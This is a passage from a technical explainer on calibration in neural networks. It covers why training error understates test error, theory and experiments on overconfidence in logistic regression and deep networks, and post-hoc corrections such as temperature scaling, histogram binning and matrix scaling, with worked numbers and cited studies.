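| 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.34 |
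| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

With 1,000 examples, the error at new inputs is 11% higher than the training error. With 60 it is almost 40 times as high.

### When the network fits every example

An interpolating network fits every training example exactly (ŷ_i = y_i), so its training error is zero. The covariance between each prediction and its training outcome is then the noise variance, σ², which makes the optimism 2σ². The error on new outcomes at the same inputs is therefore 2σ². Half of it comes from noise in the new outcomes and half from noise in the training outcomes, which the network has memorised.

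These figures are the same for every interpolating network, good or bad, so the formula can't be used to tell them apart. Patil and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, as data accumulate, some interpolating models come to predict as well at new inputs as the true means would, yet their error at the training inputs stays at twice the noise variance.

At new inputs, the effect of noise in the training outcomes depends on how the model combines them. In the linear methods that Luan and colleagues study, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, and their noise adds σ² times the sum of the squared weights to the prediction's variance. A method that copies the nearest outcome passes on all of that outcome's noise, while one that averages 20 outcomes equally passes on a twentieth as much. An interpolating model has to reproduce each outcome at its training input, but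 it can average outcomes at the inputs in between. In an example with 100 training cases and up to 300 features, Patil and colleagues found that the model with the lowest error at new inputs had more features than cases.

A network that interpolates its training data can still be accurate, but its training error is useless as an estimate of that accuracy. Any estimate has to come from cases the network did not fit, using either a separate test set or methods such as cross-validation and the bootstrap, which leave some cases out of each fit.

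### From errors to confidence

Efron's formula is for squared error, but cross-entropy behaves similarly. When a correctly specified model has many more examples (n) than parameters (d), its cross-entropy is lower on the training set than on new cases by about d/n, a classical result that underlies the Akaike information criterion. The probabilities that fit the training set best are therefore not the best ones for new cases. In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) similarly note that the true probabilities minimise cross-entropy only in expectation over the whole population, which a small training set approximates poorly.

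Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, apply the comparison of training and test data to calibration itself:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

This inequality is true of any two numbers. The substance is in two claims about its terms, both of which Carrell and colleagues state informally and support with experiments, not proofs:

- The training ECE is close to zero in most networks trained with cross-entropy, whatever their design, size, training time or number of examples, and even while they still misclassify many training cases.
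- The difference between test and training ECE is no larger than the difference between test and training error (the generalisation gap).

If both claims hold, the test ECE is at most about as large as the generalisation gap. A network with a training error of 3% and a test error of 10% would have a test ECE of at most about 7%. A network with errors of 30% and 31% would have a test ECE of at most about 1%, despite being much less accurate.

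Carrell and colleagues used the cars and trucks from CIFAR-5m, a collection of about 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They trained eight small vision transformers for 100 passes on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images. The test ECE of these networks rose almost linearly with their test error. They also trained a network on fresh images in every pass, so that it could not memorise any of them. Its ECE, measured at different points in training, stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors.

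The contrast suggests that a high error rate doesn't by itself make a network overconfident. A network that has barely started learning makes many mistakes, but it makes about as many on the training images as on new ones, so its confidence can match its accuracy on both.

Carrell and colleagues also followed one network through its training on 10,000 images. For roughly the first 600 batches, test error and test ECE fell together. By about batch 1,000 the network gave most of its answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, and its test ECE was rising even though its test error was still falling. By batch 4,032 the training error and training ECE were approaching zero, and the test ECE was close to the test error.

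### Why the ECE approaches the error rate

If training continues long after a network fits every example, its confidence on new images approaches 1, whether or not its answers are right. Nearly all predictions then fall into the top bin, and the ECE is 1 minus the accuracy, which is the test error. A network with a 20% error rate would have an ECE of 20%, while its confidence implied no errors.

Real training stops short of this limit. The WideResNet from 2017 had an ECE of 15% and an error of 28%, which put it a little over halfway to the limit.

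The same arithmetic shows that part of the second claim needs no experiment. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which can't be more than its test error. If it also fits the training set perfectly, with a training ECE of zero, its generalisation gap equals its test error, so the claim must hold. The experiments matter for the earlier stages of training and for networks that never fit their data perfectly. Carrell and colleagues found that the claim held throughout training for six types of network, including ResNets, vision transformers and AlexNet, and they repeated the tests with ten classes and 25,000 images. They trained without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). *Performance Control in Early Exiting* reports a similar reliability diagram and test error for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

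The claim about training ECE is less secure. In small networks trained with cross-entropy, Morosini and colleagues found that training ECE started low, rose as training became less stable, and later fell. With mean squared error, training ECE rose and stayed high because the networks became underconfident. The claim is therefore safest for networks at the end of training with cross-entropy.

Several later papers turn parts of this account into theorems. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, proved for two-class problems that the expected difference between training and test ECE is at most

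√(8 × (I + B log 2) / n)

Here B is the number of bins, and I measures how much the difference in ECE reveals about which examples the network trained on. The bound shrinks as n grows, as long as I doesn't grow as fast. But it is very loose for small datasets. Even if I is zero, it allows a difference of 0.28 with 500 examples and 7 bins, and 0.087 with 20,000 examples and 27 bins.

Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, proved a similar result for a measure of calibration that doesn't use bins, and gave conditions under which two-layer networks are both accurate and calibrated. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) bounds this measure on the training data for models with a penalty on large weights. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, proved that calibration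 carries over from training to test data if replacing one training example barely changes the distribution of trained networks. Training methods that add noise to protect the privacy of individual examples have this property, but ordinary training isn't guaranteed to. None of these theorems proves that the generalisation gap bounds the calibration gap in ordinary deep networks, so the support for that claim is still empirical.

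### Overconfidence with more data than parameters

Networks may become overconfident even without memorising their data. Bai and colleagues studied logistic regression, which has too few parameters to memorise its data and is in effect a two-class network without hidden layers. It computes a raw score z as a weighted sum of the inputs, then turns z into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

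They made the conditions as favourable as possible. The labels really do come from a logistic model, with true weights w*. The inputs are independent and follow a bell-shaped distribution, and there are many more examples than parameters. The model minimises the ordinary cross-entropy without any regularisation. They proved that it is still overconfident at every stated probability p between 0.5 and 1, by about

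C_p × d/n

where C_p is positive and depends on p and on the length of w*. The theorem describes the limit in which n and d grow together and their ratio d/n settles at a small value. In this limit the average calibration error is also proportional to d/n.

The proof starts from an exact expression for the overconfidence at p:

p − E_Z[ σ( (‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) × cos θ × σ⁻¹(p) + sin θ × ‖w*‖ × Z ) ]

Here ŵ stands for the fitted weights, the double bars for the length of a vector, θ for the angle between ŵ and w*, and Z for a random number from the standard bell curve. σ⁻¹(p) is the raw score that the model turns into the probability p. The large bracket contains the true score of an input with this fitted score. Its first term is the part that the fitted weights capture, and its second is the part they miss, which varies from input to input.

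Both the length and the direction of ŵ contribute to overconfidence. Noise in the training labels gives each fitted weight a random error. With many weights, these errors lengthen the vector in directions unrelated to w*, so the fitted scores are too extreme. They also turn ŵ away from w*, which makes cos θ less than 1. This shrinks the first term further and makes the second term larger. The second term averages zero, but it still moves the probability towards 0.5 because σ flattens at high scores, so a random increase in the score adds less probability than an equal decrease removes.

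Bai and colleagues simulated this with n = 2,000 and d = 100, or 20 examples per parameter, setting the length of w* to 1 and averaging over five datasets. The model was overconfident at every confidence level, and its reliability curve almost matched the theoretical one. Under their approximation for small d/n, ŵ is about 16% too long and points about 25 degrees away from w*. For an input with a stated probability of 0.9, the fitted score is 2.20, but the part of the true score that ŵ captures is only about 1.71, which corresponds to a probability of 0.85. Averaging over the part that ŵ misses lowers this to about 0.84, so the model is overconfident by about 6 percentage points.

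When the same simulation was run with 400, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, overconfidence increased as the number of examples fell. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives overconfidence of a little over 1 percentage point at p = 0.9.

The textbook view that such estimates are about as likely to be too low as too high assumes that d stays fixed as n grows. In that case, the calibration error fluctuates randomly around zero by an amount proportional to 1/√n, which eventually becomes much larger than the bias, which is proportional to d/n. If d grows along with n, the bias is larger. Ignoring constants, this happens when d exceeds √n, which is about 45 for 2,000 examples.

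Bai and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from five classes, using the 3,072 raw pixel values as inputs. The model was overconfident. This could have been because photographs don't follow a logistic model, so they drew new labels at random from the fitted model's probabilities and trained again. The logistic model was now correct by construction, but the overconfidence was even greater.

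### A case of underconfidence

Whether a model is overconfident depends partly on the function that converts its scores into probabilities. Bai and colleagues extended the theorem to other functions in place of σ, each with a matching loss. At positive scores where the function is concave (its curve bends downward), the model is overconfident if d/n is small enough. The logistic function is concave at all positive scores.

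They then constructed a function that curves upward at small positive scores:

1/2 + (z − sin z) / (4π) for z between −2π and 2π

A model with this function is underconfident at probabilities between 0.5 and about 0.51, both in theory and in simulation. The effect is tiny, and it can't extend to all probabilities because a curve that rises towards 1 must eventually flatten. The example is useful mainly because it shows that the sign of the error depends on the shape of the function and doesn't follow automatically from having little data.

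### Noise, the wrong model and too little data

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, made the setting slightly more realistic. In their problem, the labels come from a probit model, whose curve resembles the logistic one without quite matching it, and the classifier is still logistic regression. The overconfidence at p is

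p − σ*( (m/q) × σ⁻¹(p) / √(1 − m²/q + τ²) )

where σ* is the probit curve and τ is the amount of label noise. The squared length of the fitted weights is q, and m measures their overlap with the true weights (both divided by d). Excess length lowers m/q, and poor alignment raises 1 − m²/q, the part of the true weights that the fit misses. The formula therefore brings together the effects of noise, limited data and a slightly wrong model.

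With heavy noise (τ = 2) and almost no regularisation, the training data become perfectly separable when there are fewer than about 2.4 examples per parameter. The weights then grow without limit, and only half of the inputs given a probability of 0.75 belong to the predicted class. A model with enormous weights gives nearly every input a probability close to 0 or 1, so an input that gets 0.75 must lie almost exactly on the boundary between the classes, where the model's predictions are little better than chance.

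As data become plentiful, the error levels off at about 0.0011 rather than zero, because a logistic curve can't reproduce a probit curve exactly. The remaining error is negligible here, but a worse mismatch could leave more. Clarté and colleagues expect some mismatch in real data, so they don't expect overconfidence to vanish in proportion to d/n the way it does in the theorem for a correct model.

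Their most informative comparison is with the Bayes-optimal classifier. It averages the predictions of all possible sets of weights rather than choosing one, and each set's share of the average depends on how well it explains the data. They proved that this classifier is perfectly calibrated at every p and for any ratio of examples to parameters. When data are very scarce, its probabilities stay close to 0.5.

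With 10 examples per parameter and moderate noise, logistic regression had a test error of 17.4% and the Bayes-optimal classifier 17.3%, but only logistic regression was overconfident. The overconfidence therefore comes from choosing the single best-fitting set of weights and treating it as certainly right, not from scarce data alone. Real networks can't copy the Bayes-optimal classifier exactly, because that requires knowing the noise level and the process that produced the data.

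Regularisation that is too strong can turn overconfidence into underconfidence, as Clarté and colleagues found when they increased the penalty on large weights. Choosing the strength by the validation loss usually gave better calibration than choosing it by the validation error, with almost the same accuracy. But choosing by the error gave better calibration in some cases with plentiful, noisy data, and with very little data, choosing by the loss left the model mildly underconfident.

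*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) derives a correction from the same geometry. The correction blends the fitted model with pure guessing, and the larger the angle between the fitted and true weights, the more guessing it adds.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Carrell and colleagues associate overconfidence with networks that fit their training data perfectly, while Bai and colleagues find it in a logistic regression model that can't. The findings are consistent because logistic regression also fits its training set better than new data, as the linear regression with 100 examples and 50 parameters did. That difference is enough to make it overconfident, and a perfect fit is the extreme case.

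The residual error that Clarté and colleagues found counts as training ECE in the inequality from Carrell and colleagues, not as part of the generalisation gap. With unlimited data, training and test ECE are the same, so an error caused by the wrong curve must appear in both. The claim that training ECE is near zero therefore fails in this case.

The accounts differ more in what they predict for deep networks. If the d/n rule carried over, doubling the number of parameters would roughly double the overconfidence, and quadrupling the data would cut it to a quarter. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) reports results that can be used to check the first prediction. In one family of small convolutional networks, the ECE was 0.013 for the smallest, rose to 0.110 at 1.2 million parameters, and then fell to 0.082 at 4.7 million. In a second family, MobileNetV2, it rose with size throughout.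 According to the paper, the smallest network's ECE was low mostly because its average confidence happened to match its accuracy. Even so, the fall from 0.110 to 0.082 is hard to reconcile with a rule based on parameter count.

That is not very surprising, because the theorem is for linear models with small d/n, whereas deep networks often have more parameters than examples, and their optimism depends on how they use those parameters. The generalisation gap is a better guide because it measures the result directly. But it is limited as an explanation because it is known only after testing on new data, when one could measure the overconfidence itself.

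### What happens when the training set grows

Recent measurements are mixed. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) examines networks that predict a quantity from particle physics and an error bar for it. The error bars became better calibrated with more training, and especially with larger training sets, as expected under both accounts.

*Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) found no such improvement. The researchers trained a classifier on images of gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them) and used its output to estimate properties of the universe, but the estimates were overconfident. To test whether too little data was the cause, they trained four models on about 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 million images. Overconfidence did not detectably fall with four times as many images, although the d/n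 rule predicts that it would fall by three quarters. The researchers acknowledge that an effect might appear only with ten times as much data or more. The generalisation gap could still explain the overconfidence, but only if the extra images also did little to close the gap.

Results for smaller datasets are also mixed. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports on a text classifier fine-tuned on different shares of a dataset labelled by a language model. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 5% of the data and by 6.6 points with all of it. The ECE was highest with 10% of the data, at 9.6%, and lowest with 20%, at 4.1%. For a much simpler classifier that only counts short sequences, the ECE rose from 12.3% with 5% of the data to 15.9% with all of it.

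These figures are weak evidence against either account. The differences between training set sizes were about as large as those between repeated runs. The training procedure also corrected the text classifier's confidence with temperatures fitted on held-back examples, and only 14 such examples were available with 5% of the data. The measured overconfidence therefore reflects both the network and an unreliable correction. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that a larger training set has solved the problem.

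More data seem to reduce overconfidence when they narrow the gap between training and test performance, but the amount needed varies widely by task. The experiments by Carrell and colleagues show this relationship most clearly, partly because they varied the number of images while keeping the task, network and number of passes the same. They also used an easy two-class task without data augmentation, so the pattern is likely to be less clear in practice.

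Large datasets don't remove uncertainty about the model. In simple Bayesian models whose parameters the data can determine, this uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. This isn't guaranteed for networks with more parameters than the data can determine. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used ensembles and approximate Bayesian methods to estimate model uncertainty in image and language networks. The uncertainty changed predictably with dataset size, but it typically wasn't negligible even with large datasets.

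## Can confidence be corrected after training with held-out data?

Several methods use a calibration set to find a rule that turns a trained network's outputs into better probabilities without changing its weights. The most popular rule has one adjustable number.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

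probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities change as follows:

| Temperature | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Temperatures above 1 lower the network's confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the network still picks the same class and its accuracy stays the same.

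Temperature scaling doesn't need the logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by T. The method therefore works on any model that outputs probabilities, including an ensemble that averages its members' predictions.

One freezes the network and picks the T that minimises the cross-entropy on the calibration set. Suppose the two logits of a two-class network always differ by 4, which gives a confidence of 0.98, but only 80 of 100 calibration answers are right. The cross-entropy is lowest at a confidence of 0.80, which requires a logit difference of 1.39. The best temperature is therefore 4/1.39, or about 2.9, and it lowers the cross-entropy from 0.82 to 0.50.

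The logits of a real network vary from input to input, so a computer has to search for the best temperature. Mattei and Loureiro write the loss in terms of β = 1/T and show that its slope is

slope = (1/β) × (actual average loss − average loss that the network's own probabilities imply)

An overconfident network has a higher loss than its probabilities imply, so the slope is positive and the search lowers β, which raises the temperature. The search stops when the actual loss equals the implied loss. The loss is also provably convex in β, meaning that its curve never bends downwards, so the search can't get stuck at a false minimum.

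Software can still get this simple problem wrong. Most implementations search over T, but the loss isn't convex in T, although it has only one minimum. Berta and colleagues found that the step sizes these implementations use sometimes gave poor results. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values of β was faster and at least as accurate.

Temperature scaling can use cross-entropy to correct the overconfidence that training with cross-entropy caused, because it fits only one parameter and fits it to examples that were not used to train the network. With 5,000 calibration images, the expected gap between calibration loss and test loss is negligible, at about 1/5,000 by the d/n rule for optimism, where d is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of examples.

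### The results from 2017

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular by comparing it with more flexible corrections. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, isotonic regression fits a rising step function, and matrix scaling lets every logit affect every class. This is a selection of their results, as ECE on test data:

| Dataset and network | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
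|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 15.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.9% | 2.0% | 6.5% | 2.4% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 4.8% | did not converge |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 8.0% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.5% | 9.1% |
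| Reuters (text) | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed over 90% of the measured calibration error for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. Guo and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset. The fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so the extra parameters made almost no difference.

They write that temperature scaling beat every other method on the image tasks, but their full results include a few exceptions. For example, histogram binning had a lower ECE for the CIFAR-10 network above and for a network that classified cars. These differences are well under one percentage point, too small to mean much with test sets of this size.

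The methods differ more clearly in their effect on accuracy, and a low ECE does not justify a large increase in error. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, histogram binning raised the test error from 27.8% to 34.8%, and matrix scaling raised it to 38.8%. On ImageNet, histogram binning more than doubled the error, from 22.3% to 48.1%.

### Why a single number works, and when it shouldn't

Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling to calibrate a model, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to a test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. Cox fitted β to a set of two-class forecasts and checked whether it differed from 1. A value below 1 meant that the probabilities varied too much, as overconfident two-class forecasts do. Medical researchers still use versions of this test.

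Mattei and Loureiro's main new theorem explains part of the method's success. A linear correction replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a table of K × K numbers for K classes and b is a list of K offsets. They prove that if such a correction never changes the chosen class, whatever the logits, then it must have the form

W = β × identity + a table with identical rows, b = the same number for every class

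The identical rows and the equal offsets add the same amount to every logit, which the softmax cancels. Only β has an effect, so the correction is temperature scaling. A more flexible correction has to be nonlinear or be allowed to change some answers.

Corrections that change a network's answers can make them more accurate. In a five-class film review task, matrix scaling lowered the error from 49.5% to 48.5%. But a very accurate network has more correct answers that could be changed to wrong ones, and for such networks Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling over other linear corrections.

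The theorem does not show that one number is enough. In the simple model of two bell-shaped clouds, dividing all logits by the right number corrects the calibration completely, but only because both clouds have the same shape. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, let the shapes differ. If s is the original two-class logit, the ideal corrected probability becomes

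σ(a s² + b s + c)

Temperature scaling has only the middle term. The squared term appears because the class with the wider spread can be more likely at both extremes of s, which a straight line cannot reproduce. Real networks are unlikely to satisfy the equal-shape condition exactly, so Mattei and Loureiro consider it an open question why temperature scaling works as well as it does.

### More flexible corrections and the data they need

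Platt scaling, an older method for two classes, replaces the logit z with az + b. The multiplier a rescales the logit, as temperature scaling does. The offset b can correct a network that favours one class too often, which temperature scaling can't do. Platt scaling needs hardly more data than temperature scaling because it fits only two numbers.

Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the correction. If 150 of the 200 calibration answers with confidences between 0.9 and 1 are right, every later answer in that range gets a confidence of 0.75. However, each bin's accuracy is estimated only from the examples in that bin. With 200 examples, the estimate typically varies by about 3 percentage points by chance, so 15 equally full bins would need 3,000 examples to reach that precision. A single accuracy estimated from all 3,000 examples would have an error of about 0.8 points.

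Isotonic regression sets its bins from the data, assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. If three neighbouring groups of equal size, in order of increasing confidence, have accuracies of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.70, it merges the last two at 0.75. It can follow a curved reliability diagram, but its steps also fit noise in a small calibration set. It may assign a class a probability of exactly zero, which makes the cross-entropy infinite if that class is correct.

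With more than two classes, binning and isotonic regression usually correct each class separately and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. A class that makes up a small share of the data provides few positive examples for its correction. For example, 5,000 calibration images from CIFAR-100 contain only about 50 of each class. Correcting classes separately can also change their ranking by probability, which explains why histogram binning changed so many answers.

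Matrix scaling fits all the numbers in W and b. Dirichlet calibration does the same with the logarithms of the probabilities in place of the logits. Both can learn, for example, that a high score for "wolf" should raise the probability of "dog", but the count of fitted numbers grows with the square of the number of classes:

| Method | Fitted numbers, K classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
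| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 20 | 200 |
| Histogram binning, 15 bins per class | 15K | 150 | 1,500 |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | K(K + 1) | 110 | 10,100 |

On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues fitted those 10,100 numbers to 5,000 images. The correction overfitted, as a network would, and left the ResNet more miscalibrated than before.

*Structured Matrix Scaling* applies temperature scaling first and then penalises every departure from it. Each group of numbers (the offsets, the diagonal of the matrix W and the rest of W) has its own penalty, which grows with the size of the group and shrinks as the calibration set grows. In the simplest version, the penalty is proportional to the group's size divided by the number of calibration examples. With 100 classes, the penalty on the 9,900 numbers off the diagonal is then 99 times as strong as the penalty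 on the 100 on the diagonal. When data are scarce, the result stays close to temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues report substantial gains over the older linear methods.

The largest comparison so far, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), mostly supports smooth, restrained corrections. It tested dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of classifier and dataset, and rated each method by how much it improved a proper scoring rule, so a method that calibrated well but damaged refinement scored lower. Smooth functions did better than binning, and problems with many classes needed methods designed for them. However, only 41 of the combinations involve images and the rest use tabular data, so the comparison is weaker evidence about deep image networks than its size suggests.

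### Small calibration sets

A small calibration set may contain no errors. A network that is right 95% of the time has about a 49% chance of getting all 14 examples right in a set of 14, and about an 8% chance of getting all 50 right in a set of 50. Mattei and Loureiro prove that when there are no errors, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. Fitting the temperature therefore pushes every confidence towards 1, which makes the network as overconfident as possible.

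One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1. This stops the correction from making the network more confident in its mistakes, but if the network makes no errors on the calibration set, it stays as overconfident as before. The limit also prevents the method from correcting a network that really is underconfident.

Berta and colleagues, in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, instead mix the scaled probabilities with a small amount of uniform guessing:

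final probability = n/(n + 1) × scaled probability + 1/(n + 1) × 1/K

where n is the number of calibration examples. With two classes, the highest possible confidence is 0.967 for 14 examples and 0.990 for 50. This rules out absolute certainty, but it can't recover information that the calibration set lacks. Even a network with an error rate of almost 6% would get 50 examples all right about one time in twenty.

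A held-out set that contains a few errors still gives a noisy estimate of accuracy. If the true accuracy is 95%, the accuracy measured on 50 examples typically differs from it by about 3 percentage points, so a 5% error rate can easily look like 2% or 8%. The fitted confidence shifts with the measured accuracy.

Experiments give a rough idea of how many examples are enough:

- *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) reports on a vision transformer for CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling left an ECE of 1.1% with 5,000 calibration images and 2.4% with 250. The test images were the same, so the difference came from the fit. Of the three methods compared, temperature scaling suffered least from the loss of data.
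- *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies matrix scaling to language models answering multiple-choice questions. With four options there are 20 numbers to fit. The correction overfitted with 50 questions and settled down with 150 to 200.
- *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) concerns networks that label every pixel of street scenes or brain scans. Results were generally stable with about 50 images, while the more flexible corrections varied most with only a handful. Each image supplies a great many labelled pixels, though neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

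The multiple-choice result suggests that calibration needs about ten examples per fitted parameter. If the same ratio held for CIFAR-100, matrix scaling without a penalty would need about 100,000 labelled images, twice as many as the training and calibration sets combined. This is a crude extrapolation from one task, but it shows why penalties or simpler methods are needed when there are many classes.

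Wrong labels cause a different problem, which a larger calibration set doesn't fix. Suppose a two-class network is right 90% of the time, and 10% of the calibration labels are wrong at random. Its predictions match only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the labels, so the fit lowers its average confidence towards 82% and makes it underconfident. Penso corrects for this by modelling how the noisy labels relate to the true ones. In this example, knowing that the noise rate is 10% is enough to recover the true accuracy: (0.82 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.90. The method needs a good estimate of the noise, which may require some carefully checked labels.

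### What one temperature leaves uncorrected

Temperature scaling moves all confidences in the same direction. If a network is overconfident in its surest answers and underconfident in its doubtful ones, a temperature that improves calibration for one group will worsen it for the other. A more flexible method, such as isotonic regression, can correct both if there is enough held-out data.

A harder problem arises when different kinds of input get the same confidence but have different accuracies. Suppose half of a hospital's scans come from a new machine and half from an old one, and a two-class network gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. The fit finds an overall accuracy of 80% and lowers every confidence to 0.80:

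| Scans | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy, before | Confidence minus accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machine | 90% | +5 points | −10 points |
| Old machine | 70% | +25 points | +10 points |
| All | 80% | +15 points | 0 |

The ECE is now zero, but the network is still overconfident on scans from the old machine, and its confidence on scans from the new one is further from its accuracy than before. Isotonic regression and histogram binning would give the same result, because they also use only the confidence. A separate temperature for each machine would solve the problem, but only if someone knows that the machine matters and has enough labelled scans from both. The text classifier with 14 calibration examples shows the drawback of dividing a small set further, since its training procedure fitted a separate temperature for each type of question.

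*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) proposes setting the temperature for each input from the gap between its two highest logits. It reports better calibration than earlier methods, even with small calibration sets. But with two classes, this gap determines the confidence, so scans from the two machines with the same confidence would still get the same correction. Correcting them differently would require information about the input that the logits don't contain.

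Methods for multicalibration (calibration within many overlapping groups at once) use such information and have theoretical guarantees. Their advantage in practice may be modest, since *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) cites recent experiments in which Platt scaling and temperature scaling were competitive with them.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can also change which answers the model is least confident in. For example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence from 0.77 to 0.64 for an input with logits 1.2, 0 and −10, and from 0.79 to 0.58 for an input with logits 2, 0 and 0. The second answer thus becomes the less confident of the two. Accuracy doesn't change, but a physician who reviews the least confident answers would see different scans.

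The choice of loss also matters. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration* points out that a lower cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a lower calibration error. Mattei and Loureiro instead choose the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy on the calibration set. They report that this method is competitive with the usual fit and can beat it on synthetic data. It corrects the average by design but does nothing more for the two machines. All these methods also assume that the calibration set resembles the data the network will receive in use, and they can fail when it doesn't.

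### Stop at the best refinement, then calibrate

If a calibration set can correct a model's confidence after training, there is less reason to stop training when calibration starts to worsen. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta et al.) suggests training for refinement and correcting calibration afterwards. The usual practice of keeping the epoch with the lowest validation loss is a compromise between refinement and calibration.

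Berta and colleagues estimate the refinement error by fitting a temperature after every epoch and recording the validation loss after applying it. They keep the model from the epoch where this corrected loss is lowest, even if the uncorrected loss has been rising for some time.

They tested the idea with two networks on three image datasets, training each network ten times for 300 epochs with a tenth of the training data held out. All three stopping rules in the table finish with temperature scaling, and the figures are average cross-entropy on test data:

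| Network and dataset | Stop at lowest loss | Stop at highest accuracy | Stop at lowest corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, house numbers | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

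The improvement over the usual rule is about 3% on CIFAR-100, clearly larger than the variation between runs, and close to zero on house numbers. On CIFAR-100 the accuracy hardly changed, so the gain came from better probabilities. The ECE also fell, from about 2% to 1.6%. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%, and stopping at the highest accuracy worked almost as well.

These results partly restore the case for the older advice to stop training at the lowest validation error, because temperature scaling removes much of the overconfidence that remains.

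Berta and colleagues also tried the method on 196 tabular datasets. The benefit was clear only with about 10,000 examples or more, which left at least 1,600 for validation. On smaller datasets the results were noisy, and the method sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The same validation examples are used to choose the epoch and fit the temperature, so both steps can overfit when the set is small. This did no visible harm on the larger datasets, since a version with cross-validation, which takes more compute, performed about equally well.

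### Learning accuracy and calibration together

A separate calibration set uses examples that could have helped train the network. The slow last layer that Kalampalikis and colleagues proposed is one way to avoid this. Other versions add a temperature or a whole matrix after the last layer and train it slowly on the same data as the rest of the network.

In tests with a 101-layer ResNet on three image datasets, corrections learned as part of the network were mostly as good as or better than the same corrections fitted afterwards on held-out data. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling failed to converge when fitted afterwards but trained without trouble as part of the network. On CIFAR-10, however, matrix scaling worked better when fitted on held-out data.

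It isn't obvious why this should work, since the correction uses only training examples, which give no direct evidence of overconfidence. The most likely explanation is that the low learning rate slows the growth of the logits. The results fit this explanation, because a single temperature, a full matrix and the slow last layer all performed very similarly. If this explanation is right, the method is closer to regularisation than to calibration, and the learning rate has to suit the length of training. Held-out data would still be needed to check the result.

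In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) change how the network is trained, but still rely on a temperature at the end. Partway through training, they find each training example's ten nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. From then on, they penalise the network for giving neighbours different probabilities.

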